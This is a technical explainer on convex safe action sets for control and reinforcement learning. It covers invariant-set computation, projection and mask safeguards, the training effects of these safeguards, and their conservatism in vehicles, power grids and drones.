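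The box fails the linear containment test. Its generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the controller u = −v maps both to (1, 0), so the first row sum is 2. No other controller helps, because the action doesn't affect the next position. The hexagon passes the test with the same controller. Its generators are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the controller maps the first two to (0.5, 0) and the third to (0, 0). One copy of (0.5, 0) can be written as the first generator and the other as the sum of the second and third, so each row sum is exactly 1.

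### Computing robust control invariant sets

The classical method starts with all states that respect the limits. Each round removes every state from which no action keeps the system in the remaining set under all disturbances. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) notes that many methods for linear systems use this kind of backward step. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant.

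If the process stops early, the remaining set can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. For the object with |p| ≤ 5, the first round keeps the state (−5, 10) because its next position is 5. But the speed is then at least 9, so the object reaches 14 or more one step later. In this example, the process ends after four rounds. The fastest forward state that remains at p = −5 has speed 4, and with full braking the object passes through −1, 2 and 4 and stops at 5. For other systems, the process may never end. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) notes that the intermediate sets are in general not robust control invariant, so they do not provide a safe controller. It therefore offers a second algorithm that approximates the largest set from inside with invariant sets.

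Schäfer and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the set and a controller for it together. They represent the set as a zonotope around a steady state x₀, with fixed generator directions and adjustable lengths. A state in the set has the form x₀ + Gλ, with every component of λ between −1 and 1. In that state, the controller applies the action u₀ + Kλ, where u₀ is the action that holds the steady state. The unknowns are the generator lengths and the matrix K.

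The computation starts with a guess from a method for linear systems. Each round then linearises the dynamics, estimates the linearisation error and solves a convex problem that makes the zonotope as large as possible under three conditions. The predicted next states must pass the linear test against the zonotope, the states between time steps must stay within their limits, and all the controller's actions must stay within theirs. The next round starts from the new zonotope. The volume never decreases, and the computation stops when the zonotope has almost stopped growing.

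The rounds use approximate predictions, so the result is only a candidate. Schäfer and colleagues then compute sets that are certain to contain all reachable states and check the conditions again. If the check fails, they enlarge the predictions and solve the problem again. This is not guaranteed to succeed eventually, so they limit the number of attempts.

They tried the method on 13 systems with 2 to 20 state variables, and 12 passed the final check. The computations for these 12 took between 3 and 124 seconds on a laptop, the longest for a chain of ten masses joined by springs and dampers. For the pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint, the optimisation converged to a set, but the check failed every time. Without this separate check, an engineer could have mistaken that set for a safe one.

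On one test system, the zonotope had 14 percent more volume than an earlier invariant ellipsoid. For a model of a jet engine, however, the zonotope was smaller than an earlier polytope with 24 faces, partly because the polytope method exploited nonlinear effects. Schäfer and Althoff later replaced linearisation with polynomial approximations in *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*, and report better results, especially in higher dimensions.

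For a linear model, if a set passes the linear test, the safeguard has an action to choose in every state of the set, because the controller's own action satisfies the constraints of the projection that checks next states. In a state x₀ + Gλ, these constraints hold with γ = −Γ₁λ, where Γ₁ is the part of Γ that belongs to the state and the controller. No component of λ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the row sums cannot grow.

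### Other failures and their signs

The computed set can be empty even when the safe state set is control invariant, because the chosen shape may not fit inside the set of safe actions. For example, a zonotope with generators of fixed length may be too big for a narrow safe action set. The solver then reports no solution, or a fallback controller takes over, in a state that should be safe. An engineer who already has a controller that keeps the system in the safe state set can prevent this by requiring the computed set to contain that controller's action. The two half-planes avoid the problem in the same way, since each must contain (0, 0).

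Published experiments don't make clear how hard it is to derive these sets for a new machine. Stolz and colleagues say that deriving them is not trivial in practice, and that they chose their four test systems because they could compute intuitive sets for those systems.

Checking containment only by sampling can miss violations in corners. Suppose the candidate set is a ten-dimensional cube with every component between −1 and 1, and safety requires the components to add up to at most 9.5. The cube is not safe, because the sum is 10 when all components are 1. But the unsafe corner makes up only about one part in four trillion of the cube, so a million random samples will almost certainly miss it. Maximising the sum over the cube finds it immediately. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, give random tests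 that quickly confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability, which makes them useful for rejecting bad candidates. In operation, this failure appears as a rare violation when many action components are near their limits together. A policy that often commands full power will reach such corners sooner than uniform sampling does.

Rounding errors and solver tolerances can also make a set slightly too large. The slope of the left tangent line is 1/√3 = 0.57735…, so the rounded condition u₂ ≥ 0.577u₁ allows paths that pass 0.3998 from the disc's centre, just inside the obstacle. Rounding up to 0.578 is safe. The same happens when a solver satisfies W = GΓ only to within its tolerance. This shows up as many tiny violations, all about the size of the tolerance. Moving the boundary inward removes them, as with Πnet.

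Underestimating a disturbance invalidates the proof. The hexagon is control invariant without disturbances, but if a gust can shift the object's position by 0.1, the object can move from (1, 0) to a position of 1.1, outside the hexagon, whatever action is taken. The clearest sign of an underestimated disturbance is a measured state outside the predicted set of next states. Unless the sensor is at fault, one such measurement shows that the model is wrong.

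Engineers often don't know the true bounds on the disturbance. In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff fit a linear model with enough uncertainty to explain every measurement in a finite set of training data, and use the model to compute a safe backup controller. The data can rule out disturbance sets that are too small to explain the measurements, but the system could still meet a larger disturbance, such as a stronger gust of wind, than any that occurred during recording.

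## How the convex set affects a policy that is still learning

Engineers often keep the safeguard switched on during training, so that the policy can make mistakes without damaging the machine. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters θ of the policy's neural network to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards collected over time. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return q(x, u) that follows if the machine takes action u in state x. For a deterministic policy, which proposes a single action π(x) in each state, the chain rule then gives

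gradient of the return = average over states of ∇θπ(x) · ∇u q(x, u)

Here ∇u q is the change in the action that increases the return fastest, and ∇θπ converts it into a change in θ. The algorithm takes a small step along this gradient, collects new data and repeats.

A stochastic policy draws its action at random, usually from a bell curve around a mean. An action's advantage is the difference between its outcome and the policy's average outcome in that state. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The gradient is the average of the advantage times ∇θ log π(u | x).

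### Many proposals, one safe action

Projection onto a convex set maps each proposed action to exactly one safe action, but it can map many proposals to the same one. With the front set u₁ ≤ 0.4, the proposals (0.5, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) all become (0.4, 0.2). The vehicle makes the same move and receives the same reward in all three cases, so the policy can't learn from the reward that (0.5, 0.2) was closer to being safe.

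Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The normal cone at a boundary point p consists of all directions n that are at least 90 degrees from every direction leading from p into the set. By the angle condition for nearest actions, a proposal projects to p exactly when it equals p + n for some n in the normal cone.

The normal cone of a polytope is a single ray at a point on a flat side, but in the plane it widens to a wedge at a corner. In the side set, for example, every proposal in the triangle with vertices (−1, −0.577), (−1, −1) and (−0.756, −1) projects to the corner (−1, −0.577).

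Aliasing also happens with non-convex sets, where proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge can share a nearest action. But a convex inner approximation exposes more proposals to aliasing. Projecting onto the vehicle's true safe set changes 12 percent of the proposals in the square, compared with 30 percent for the front set and 50 percent for the side set.

### The Jacobian of the projection

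The projection's Jacobian is the matrix that converts a small change in the proposal into the resulting change in the safe action. For a polytope, suppose the nearest action p lies on certain faces, which are the active constraints. Except at proposals on the border between two cases, a small change δ in the proposal leaves the same faces active. The nearest action can then move only in directions that lie in all of these faces. If the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those free directions, the nearest action moves by the part of δ that lies along them:

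change in safe action = NNᵀδ

So the Jacobian is NNᵀ. For the front set, N is (0, 1), so a sideways change to the proposal changes the safe action by the same amount, and a forward change has no effect. For the left tangent line, N is (0.866, 0.5), so changing the proposal by (0.1, 0) changes the safe action by (0.075, 0.043). A change straight toward the set has no effect.

When k independent faces are active and the action has n components, the projected action can move in only n − k independent directions. At a corner in the plane it cannot move in any direction, so the projection's Jacobian is zero. Small changes to a proposal therefore have no effect on the projected action within the triangle of proposals that project to the side set's corner.

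For a ball with centre c and radius r, the nearest action to an outside proposal u is

c + r(u − c)/‖u − c‖

Moving the proposal directly toward or away from the centre doesn't change this point. Moving it sideways moves the point by r/ρ times as much, where ρ is the proposal's distance from the centre. If d is the unit vector from the centre to the proposal, the Jacobian is therefore

(r/ρ)(I − ddᵀ)

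For example, a ball of radius 0.4 around (0, 0) contains only safe actions. If the policy proposes (1, 0), shifting that proposal sideways by 0.1 moves the safe action by 0.04. Gros and colleagues derive a general formula that covers both cases, N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where the matrix H accounts for the curvature of the active constraints.

Balls and ellipsoids have no corners, so the gradient loses only one direction for any unsafe proposal. In the plane, some of the gradient can therefore always reach the policy. If the action has only one component, however, every bounded closed convex set is an interval, and the Jacobian is zero for all unsafe proposals.

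The lost gradient direction can keep a policy from reaching the best safe action. Suppose the best action is (0, 0.3), inside the front set, and the return falls with distance from it. A policy that proposes (1, 0.1) learns to change the second component to 0.3, but the gradient leaves the first component at 1, so the vehicle takes the action (0.4, 0.3). If the executed action is at a corner of the set, the policy receives no gradient in that state, although training in other states may still change its proposal because all states share θ.

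### Biased gradients and Q-learning

Gros and colleagues show that leaving the Jacobian out of a deterministic policy's gradient generally biases it. With a stochastic policy, many different draws land on the same boundary point, so the safe actions have no ordinary probability density. The gradient stays unbiased if the algorithm combines the drawn action's log-probability with the executed action's advantage.

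Projection can also give poor results in Q-learning, which has no separate policy network and picks the action with the best estimated outcome. Suppose the estimated cost of an action is

(u₁ − 1)² + 1.6(u₁ − 1)u₂ + u₂²

The lowest-cost action is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the front set gives (0.4, 0), which has a cost of 0.36, but the lowest-cost safe action is (0.4, 0.48), with a cost of 0.13. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend minimising the estimated cost over the safe set instead of projecting afterwards.

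### Safeguard in the environment or in the policy

An engineer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment. The critic then estimates returns for proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. Alternatively, the engineer can make the safeguard the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection.

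Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. In each, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a safe action, and the safe action to a reward and a next state. The safeguard is assumed to turn proposals into safe actions deterministically, so the same θ produces the same probabilities of rewards and next states in both arrangements.

If some safe policy then did better than the best policy with the safeguard in the environment, the safe policy's actions could be used as proposals to that safeguard. Each safe action projects to itself, so the resulting policy would do equally well, which is a contradiction. This argument would also work for a non-convex set with a fixed rule for ties, but the Jacobian would then contain no information about jumps in the safe action.

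Training can differ depending on whether the safeguard is in the environment or in the policy, even when the best achievable return is the same. Projection maps actions that differ only in certain directions to the same safe action. If the safeguard is in the environment, a perfect critic assigns those actions the same value, so its gradient in those directions is zero. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a real critic is imperfect, so its errors may leave some gradient there, whereas the projection's Jacobian always removes it when the safeguard is in the policy.

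They compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a two-rotor drone, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used two algorithms, TD3 with deterministic policies and A2C with stochastic ones, and trained each configuration seven times. For A2C, which learns the values of states but not of actions, they prove that both arrangements produce identical updates.

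TD3's average returns were as follows (higher is better). Each result with a remedy is the best across four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Policy, no remedy | Environment, distance penalty | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
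| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the safeguard in the policy gave worse results on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs failed to converge. The results varied widely. On the drone, the standard deviation was 6.8 with the safeguard in the environment and 16.8 with it in the policy.

### Penalties for unsafe proposals

The distance penalty subtracts w‖u − p‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, p is the nearest safe action, and w is a weight. For a convex set, the gradient of the squared distance is 2(u − p) at every proposal. Reducing the penalty therefore moves the proposal straight toward p, which is the direction that the projection's Jacobian removes from the gradient.

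When the safeguard is part of the policy, changing the reward doesn't help, because the gradient still has to pass through the safeguard's Jacobian. Earlier work therefore added the squared distance to the policy's training objective as a distance loss. This loss covers only the current step, and its gradient falls to zero at the boundary, so it cannot push the policy into the interior.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the total present and future penalty for each proposed action. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the projection. In a demonstration with a single fixed state, the penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the distance loss left it on the boundary.

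Of the two remedies, the penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the building, while the distance loss did better on the point robot, whose best safe actions usually lie on the boundary. For TD3, at least one remedy always matched or beat the distance penalty applied in the environment, according to the paper's statistical tests. Choosing the best of four weights favours the remedies somewhat.

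With A2C, the effect of a remedy could depend strongly on both the problem and the weight. On the pendulum, A2C's return was −177 without a remedy and between −7 and −8 with the distance loss, for all four weights. On the point robot, A2C did best without a remedy, with a return of −19.5. The distance penalty with the largest weight lowered the return to −56.1.

Differentiating through the projection also made TD3 training take about 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as with the safeguard in the environment. The increase was smallest for the point robot, where the projection only has to keep an action inside a given set. On the other tasks, it has to keep a whole set of possible next states inside the safe state set. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster projection layers, such as Πnet, to reduce this slowdown.

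### The ray mask

A convex safe set also makes it possible to avoid projection altogether. Stolz and colleagues shrink the whole action space U into the safe set along rays from the safe set's centre c:

safe action = c + (λₛ/λ)(u − c)

Here λₛ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in the direction of u, and λ is the distance to the edge of U in the same direction. This ray mask is one-to-one because it shrinks all actions on a ray by the same positive factor, which keeps them distinct, and different rays meet only at the centre.

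The front set has its centre at (−0.3, 0). Straight ahead from the centre, the edge of the set is 0.7 away and the edge of U is 1.3 away, so the scaling factor is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The proposals (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which projection would map to the same action, become (0.4, 0) and (0.13, 0). But the mask also changes safe actions. If the policy proposes (0, 0) to stop the vehicle, the mask returns (−0.14, 0), and the vehicle moves backwards. To stop, the policy must learn to propose about (0.26, 0).

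Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable, apart from a tiny region around the centre. The gradient along the ray still shrinks, in this example by the same factor of 0.54. They also propose a hyperbolic version, which uses tanh to leave most safe actions nearly unchanged. It would move the proposal (0, 0) only to about (−0.003, 0), but at (1, 0) it would shrink the gradient along the ray to a tenth of its size.

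Walter and colleagues note that the ray mask also works for star-shaped sets, which contain the whole segment from the centre to each of their points. The vehicle's true safe action set is star-shaped around (0, 0), because shortening a safe move keeps it safe, so a ray mask centred there could reach every safe action. However, the distance from (0, 0) to the edge of the set drops from 1.15 to 0.69 at the tangent lines, so the mask's output would jump at those lines.

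### The generator mask

If the safe set is a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G, the policy can choose the generator coefficients z instead of an action:

safe action = c + Gz, with every zᵢ between −1 and 1

Every such choice is safe, so this generator mask needs no projection. With more generators than action components, different coefficients can give the same action. For example, in the hexagon with generators (0.46, 0), (0, 0.26) and (0.46, 0.26), the coefficients (s, s, −s) give the centre for any s. The policy can still improve the action in every direction, because the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the critic's gradient multiplied by Gᵀ. Since the generators span the plane, this product is zero only if the critic's gradient is zero.

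Stolz and colleagues tested both masks with the algorithm PPO on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each. They also tested a third method, which truncates the policy's probability distribution to the safe set. For comparison, they ran PPO without a safeguard and with random replacement of excluded actions. The average returns were:

| Method | Point robot | Two-rotor drone | 3D drone | Two-legged walker |
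|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safeguard | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncated distribution | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

The masks clearly beat random replacement on the point robot and the walker, but on the drones all these methods performed about equally well. PPO without a safeguard did badly on the walker because the simulation ended an episode whenever an action exceeded the power limit. Without that rule, PPO reached 2,178, but only 0.05 percent of its actions respected the limit.

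On the walker, the generator mask required the policy to choose 36 coefficients for six action components. Stolz and colleagues think this explains why the generator mask did worse than the ray mask. In early trials with 12 generators, it did better than the ray mask, even though the smaller zonotope excluded more permitted actions. A closer fit to the true set can therefore make learning harder.

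### Projection and the ray mask compared

Stolz and colleagues did not test projection, but Walter and colleagues compared it with the ray mask. Their main algorithm, SHAC, uses a differentiable simulator to compute how the reward changes with the action, through both the machine's dynamics and the safeguard. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the returns of only the runs that converged.

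On a simulated drone, SHAC reached a return of −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding a distance loss raised the return with projection to the level reached without a safeguard. On the pendulum, whose action has one component, two of the ten runs with projection got stuck, and one still did when the distance loss was added. None got stuck with the ray mask.

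Which safeguard did better depended on the learning algorithm. On a building-energy task, SHAC scored about −8,800 with the ray mask and −89,200 with projection. PPO did far better with projection, scoring about −2,300 compared with −339,000 with the ray mask, although three of its ten projection runs failed to converge. Walter and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result with the ray mask to slower learning along the rays. PPO treated the safeguard as part of the environment, so it did not use the mask's Jacobian.

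They also tried a ray mask that takes less computation and leaves safe actions unchanged. With SHAC, it did worse on the drone, at −432 instead of −251, and reached about −79,600 on the building task. They conclude that a safeguard's smoothness seems to matter more for learning than how rarely it intervenes. On the pendulum, training took about 4.5 to 5 times as long with projection as without a safeguard, and 7.5 to 10 times as long with the standard ray mask.

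### Newer methods

Newer work still uses projection. Yun and colleagues train a policy through a differentiable projection layer. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) combines projection with discrete choices. Its method first selects a discrete action that meets capacity and ordering constraints, then solves a quadratic programme for the robot's motion.

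Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) return to the truncated distribution in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. Truncation sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and divides the remaining density by Z, the probability that the original policy would have drawn a safe action. Z depends on the policy's parameters θ, so it affects the gradient. The 2024 method treated Z as a constant because its gradient was too hard to compute. Stolz et al. now argue that such approximations severely harm performance.

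The new method estimates Z using two boxes, one inside the safe set and one around it, because Z has an exact formula for a box if the policy draws each action component independently from a bell curve. The method also speeds up sampling, which is slow when few of the policy's draws are safe. For example, if a policy draws u₁ from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, only 2.3 percent of its draws satisfy u₁ ≤ 0.4, so finding a safe one takes 44 attempts on average. After a limited number of attempts (100 in the sampling tests), the new method switches to a random walk inside the safe set. The paper reports significantly better performance on three benchmarks when these quantities are estimated accurately.

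Truncation doesn't need a unique nearest action, so the safe set can be non-convex or consist of separate pieces. The method can approximate such a set with a union of boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action components. The random walk requires a convex set, so for a union of separate convex sets, the method first picks one at random, weighted by how much of the policy's probability each contains, and then samples within it. For other non-convex sets, it mainly has to rely on repeated attempts. If these fail, it uses a known safe action, which biases the sampling.

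## What the discarded safe actions cost

The safe actions that a convex set leaves out matter only if they would have helped the machine do its task, so the loss depends on the task as well as on the set.

### Measuring conservatism

The simplest measure of the loss is the share of the safe area, or volume, that the convex set keeps. An engineer can also record how often the safeguard changes a proposed action and by how much, or count the routes that are no longer possible. Another measure is the share of safe states in which the set is empty. That share was a quarter for the box of positions and speeds that wasn't control invariant.

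Lost performance is the measure most closely tied to the machine's task. It is the gap between the best policy that may use every safe action and the best policy restricted to the convex set. A policy trained without the safeguard can lose more when the safeguard projects its actions. Gros and colleagues expect this extra loss to depend on the problem but don't estimate it.

For the vehicle facing the disc, we can work out most of these measures by hand. Suppose its goal is at (3, 0), directly behind the disc, and a simple policy always heads straight for the goal as fast as the limits allow. The safeguard redraws its set at every step, keeping the edge of the front set perpendicular to the shortest line to the disc and the edge of the side set on the left tangent line. With the true safe set, the safeguard breaks ties to the left.

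| | True safe set | Front set | Side set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area at the start | 3.53 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of the safe area kept | 100% | 79% | 57% |
| Random proposals changed | 12% | 30% | 50% |
| Average size of a change | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Sides on which one move can pass the disc's centre | left and right | none | left |
| Steps to the goal, simple policy | 4 | never arrives | 4 |
| Steps to the goal, best policy | 3 | 4 | 3 |

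The front set keeps more area and changes random proposals less often and by smaller amounts. But it changes the simple policy's first proposal from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0), which takes the vehicle up to the disc. Every forward move from there is unsafe, so the next proposal becomes (0, 0). Because the vehicle hasn't moved, the policy proposes the same action again, and the vehicle stays there permanently.

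With the side set, (1, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.433), which takes the vehicle to the left of the disc, almost level with its centre. The straight path to the goal is then clear, and the vehicle arrives three steps later. The side set excludes 43 percent of the safe actions, yet the vehicle reaches the goal as fast as it would with the true set.

The last row of the table gives the loss that remains when the policy adapts to the safeguard. With the front set as the safeguard, the best policy first swerves with (0.4, 1) and takes only one step more than the minimum. Most of the simple policy's failure therefore comes from the combination of that policy and this set.

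The ranking can change with a different goal. The proposed action (1, −0.8) is safe and takes the vehicle past the disc on the right. The front set changes it to (0.4, −0.8), which still moves the vehicle to the right. The side set changes it twice as much, to (0.40, 0.23), which moves the vehicle to the left.

### Separating convexity from other causes

A single figure for conservatism can combine the effect of convexity with those of disturbances and of approximate predictions or containment tests.

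Suppose gusts can push the vehicle up to 0.1 off its path, so the path must stay 0.5 from the disc's centre. Suppose also that the software encloses this enlarged disc in a square to simplify the test. If the engineer makes these allowances first and then chooses the front set, the area shrinks as follows:

- from 3.53 to 3.29 because of the gusts
- to 2.75 because of the square
- to 2.60 because of the front set's straight edge

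If the engineer starts with the front set, the area falls to 2.80. Allowing for gusts then reduces it to 2.60, and the square makes no further difference. The total loss is the same in either order, but convexity accounts for 0.73 of it in this order and only 0.15 in the other. An engineer can isolate the loss due to convexity by comparing the convex set with a non-convex one that makes the same allowances. If gusts really are that strong, the actions lost to them are unsafe, so excluding them is not conservative.

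Area is an even poorer guide for the side set. Its edge passes through (0, 0), the centre of the square of possible actions, so the set always covers half of that square. Its area is 2 whether the edge rises at 30 degrees (the original disc), 39 degrees (with gusts) or 59 degrees (with the enclosing square), but the longest forward move drops from 1 to 0.6 when the software uses the enclosing square.

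The safeguard of Kochdumper and colleagues projects onto the non-convex set, but it still discards some safe actions for a reason unrelated to convexity. In their small example with the two-faced obstacle, noise can shift the final value of x₁ by only 0.01. Their computed set of reachable states allows for a shift of 0.1 because it must also cover the error of an approximate prediction. The action (−0.625, 0.3) gives 4x₁ + x₂ = 13.7, and values of 14 or more can be unsafe. Noise can raise this value by at most 0.04, so the action is safe. The safeguard excludes it because the computed set allows for an increase of 0.4, which would bring the value to 14.1.

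### Unwanted resting points

The vehicle stopped in front of the disc is an example of a known problem with barrier-function safeguards. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that such safeguards can create resting points away from the goal. Some of these points are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push.

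Their controller uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. At each moment, the controller looks for a small action that satisfies the barrier condition and also lowers V at a required rate. If it can't do both, safety takes priority. When the action is the vehicle's velocity and V is convex, the vehicle can come to rest on the obstacle's edge only where the gradients of V and the barrier function h lie along the same line. Such a point is stable if

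H_V − cH_h

is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Here H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, which describe their curvature, and c is the non-negative number for which ∇V = c∇h.

The same comparison of curvatures explains how the vehicle behaves when it moves in small steps. Let V be half the squared distance to the goal at (3, 0), and let h be half the squared distance to the disc's centre, minus a constant. At (0.4, 0), the gradients of V and h are (−2.6, 0) and (−0.4, 0), so their ratio is c = 6.5. Both functions have second derivative 1 in the direction tangent to the disc, so the second derivative of V minus c times that of h is 1 − 6.5 = −5.5. The resting point is therefore unstable. It is the point on the disc's edge farthest from the goal, so a vehicle that slips a little to either side gets closer to the goal as it slides around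 the disc.

Suppose the engineer replaces the disc with a fixed straight boundary at x₁ = 0.4 that the vehicle may never cross. A straight boundary has no curvature, so the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, and the resting point is stable. The point (0.4, 0) is the closest point on this line to the goal, so a vehicle that slips sideways slides back to it.

With the fixed boundary, a vehicle that starts slightly to the left of the centre line, at (0, 0.1), ends up stuck at (0.4, 0). Its sideways distance from the centre line shrinks to 0.067, 0.041 and 0.025 in the first three steps. If the safeguard redraws the front set at every step, the same vehicle reaches (1.18, 0.74) after three steps and has a clear way to the goal. Only a vehicle that starts exactly on the centre line still gets stuck. Fixing one convex set in space can therefore turn a rare problem into one that affects every vehicle starting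 in front of the boundary.

A round obstacle can also have a stable resting point. In an example from Reis and colleagues, the goal is at (0, 0), the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), and V is 3x₁² + ½x₂², which penalises sideways deviation heavily. At the top of the disc, the difference of curvatures along the edge is 6 − 3 = 3, so the point is stable. Even a vehicle that started at (4, 4), well away from the disc, failed to reach the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) describes where all the resting points lie for control-affine systems in general.

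*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* studies the simpler case in which the safeguard only corrects a controller that would reach the goal from any state without it. All unwanted resting points then lie on the boundary of the safe state set, where the safeguard cancels the controller's motion. Choosing another barrier function for the same safe set, or another α, does not remove them.

For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the paper proves under some technical conditions that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. A saddle attracts the system only from a thin set of starting states, such as the centre line in front of the disc. No continuous safe controller can bring the system to the goal from every start around such an obstacle, so if the system has no endless loops, at least one unwanted resting point must exist. Convexity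 therefore does not cause every stop, though a fixed straight boundary can make a stop far more likely.

In three dimensions, the system can also keep moving without reaching its goal. The paper gives an example in which the state circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle.

### Electricity grids

Some of the clearest measurements come from electricity grids. A local network operator wants to know how much power solar panels, batteries and flexible loads can exchange with the network before a voltage or current exceeds its limit. Voltages and currents depend nonlinearly on these exchanges, so the set of safe exchanges is often non-convex.

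Power engineers call a convex inner approximation of this set a convex restriction. *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (2018) contrasts it with a convex relaxation, which encloses the true set and so may include exchanges that the network can't handle. *Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment* (2025) constructs a convex restriction from the relation between the squared current in each line, the power flows and the voltage. This relation is a curved surface, so it is not a convex set. The method replaces the exact squared current with an upper and a lower bound. The squared current is a convex function of the other quantities, so a tangent plane never lies above it and gives the lower bound.

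*Convex inner approximation of the feeder hosting capacity limits on dispatchable demand* (2019) compares a convex inner set with the larger region from a common linear model. Full power-flow calculations showed that settings from the linear model broke voltage limits, while those from the inner set did not. The linear model's region was therefore larger partly because it included unsafe settings.

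Liu and Paolone (2026), in *Explicit Convex Inner Approximation of TSO-DSO Flexibility Regions*, compared convex sets with non-convex regions in nine networks. Each region contains the combinations of active and reactive power that a local network can exchange with the main grid. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and affects the voltage. They traced the non-convex region by using the full nonlinear equations to find how far the exchange could go in each of 50 directions. They built the convex set by adding a penalty on power losses and increasing it until the convex hull of the resulting region fitted inside a region they had already checked.

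| Network | Share of area kept | Time for non-convex region (s) | Time for convex set (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 74% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 12 nodes | 79% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 33 nodes | 95% | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 74 nodes | 95% | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| 85 nodes | 97% | 0.45 | 2.13 |
| Swiss network, 87 nodes | 93% | 0.51 | 2.86 |
| 94 nodes | 99% | 0.57 | 2.78 |
| 118 nodes | 98% | 0.66 | 3.42 |
| 141 nodes | 46% | 0.90 | 10.09 |

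In six of the nine networks, the convex set kept at least 93 percent of the area. The 141-node network lost more than half, which Liu and Paolone attribute to the strongly non-convex shape of its region. The 118-node network lost only 2 percent, so size alone doesn't explain the loss.

These percentages don't measure the effect of convexity alone. The 4-node network's region has only a slight dent, yet its convex set is 26 percent smaller. Part of that reduction probably comes from the penalty, which pulls the whole boundary toward the exchange with the smallest power losses. The non-convex region is also an imperfect baseline, because tracing its boundary doesn't guarantee that every point inside is safe. Comparing areas also counts every exchange equally, although an operator may need some urgently and others never.

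### Drones and robot vehicles

Motion planners for drones and robots often build a corridor, a chain of overlapping convex regions, and look for the best path inside it. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) compares this approach with a planner called ACTOR, which can switch between all the convex regions while it improves the path. One test has a wall with several openings and prescribes the vehicle's motion at the start and finish. The researchers also computed the best possible path with a mixed-integer solver.

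The corridor planner built its corridor around the shortest path and produced sharp turns and aggressive manoeuvres, while ACTOR found the best path. In a second test, with obstacles represented as a point cloud, ACTOR's path was also substantially smoother than the corridor planner's. The paper shows these differences in pictures and gives no percentages.

The wall test also included a planner that handles the obstacles directly, without a convex corridor. It too produced sharp turns when it started from the same shortest path. Much of the loss therefore came from choosing an opening before considering how the vehicle moves. A convex corridor prevents the planner from switching to another opening, but a non-convex method that searches only near its starting path can also fail to switch.

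*Fast Near Time-Optimal Motion Planning for Holonomic Vehicles in Structured Environments* (2026) reports a similar limitation for robot vehicles that can move in any direction. Its planner chooses a chain of rectangles along the shortest route, which isn't always the fastest. In one case, a sampling-based planner found a faster path outside the rectangles. According to the paper, rectangles may also cover the free space poorly among irregular obstacles. But they make the computation faster, because the planner can treat the limits in each direction separately.

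The width of a corridor can also matter. *Model Predictive Path-Following Control for a Quadrotor* (2025) reports simulations in which a drone followed a wavy path either exactly or with room to deviate within a corridor. The corridor cut the flight time by about 25 seconds, or 35 percent. The longer flight came from an overly tight set, and a tight non-convex set would also slow the drone.

Direct evidence for buildings is weaker. Markgraf and colleagues' building-energy experiments compared ways of training with a projection safeguard, but all of them assumed convex safe sets, so they don't measure how much a non-convex set would have helped.

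### When a smaller set helps

Leaving out actions can also help, because a policy that learns by trial and error wastes time on actions that are impossible, forbidden or plainly unhelpful. On all four tasks that Stolz and colleagues tested, the policies restricted to a convex set learned faster and ended with higher rewards than PPO with the full action space.

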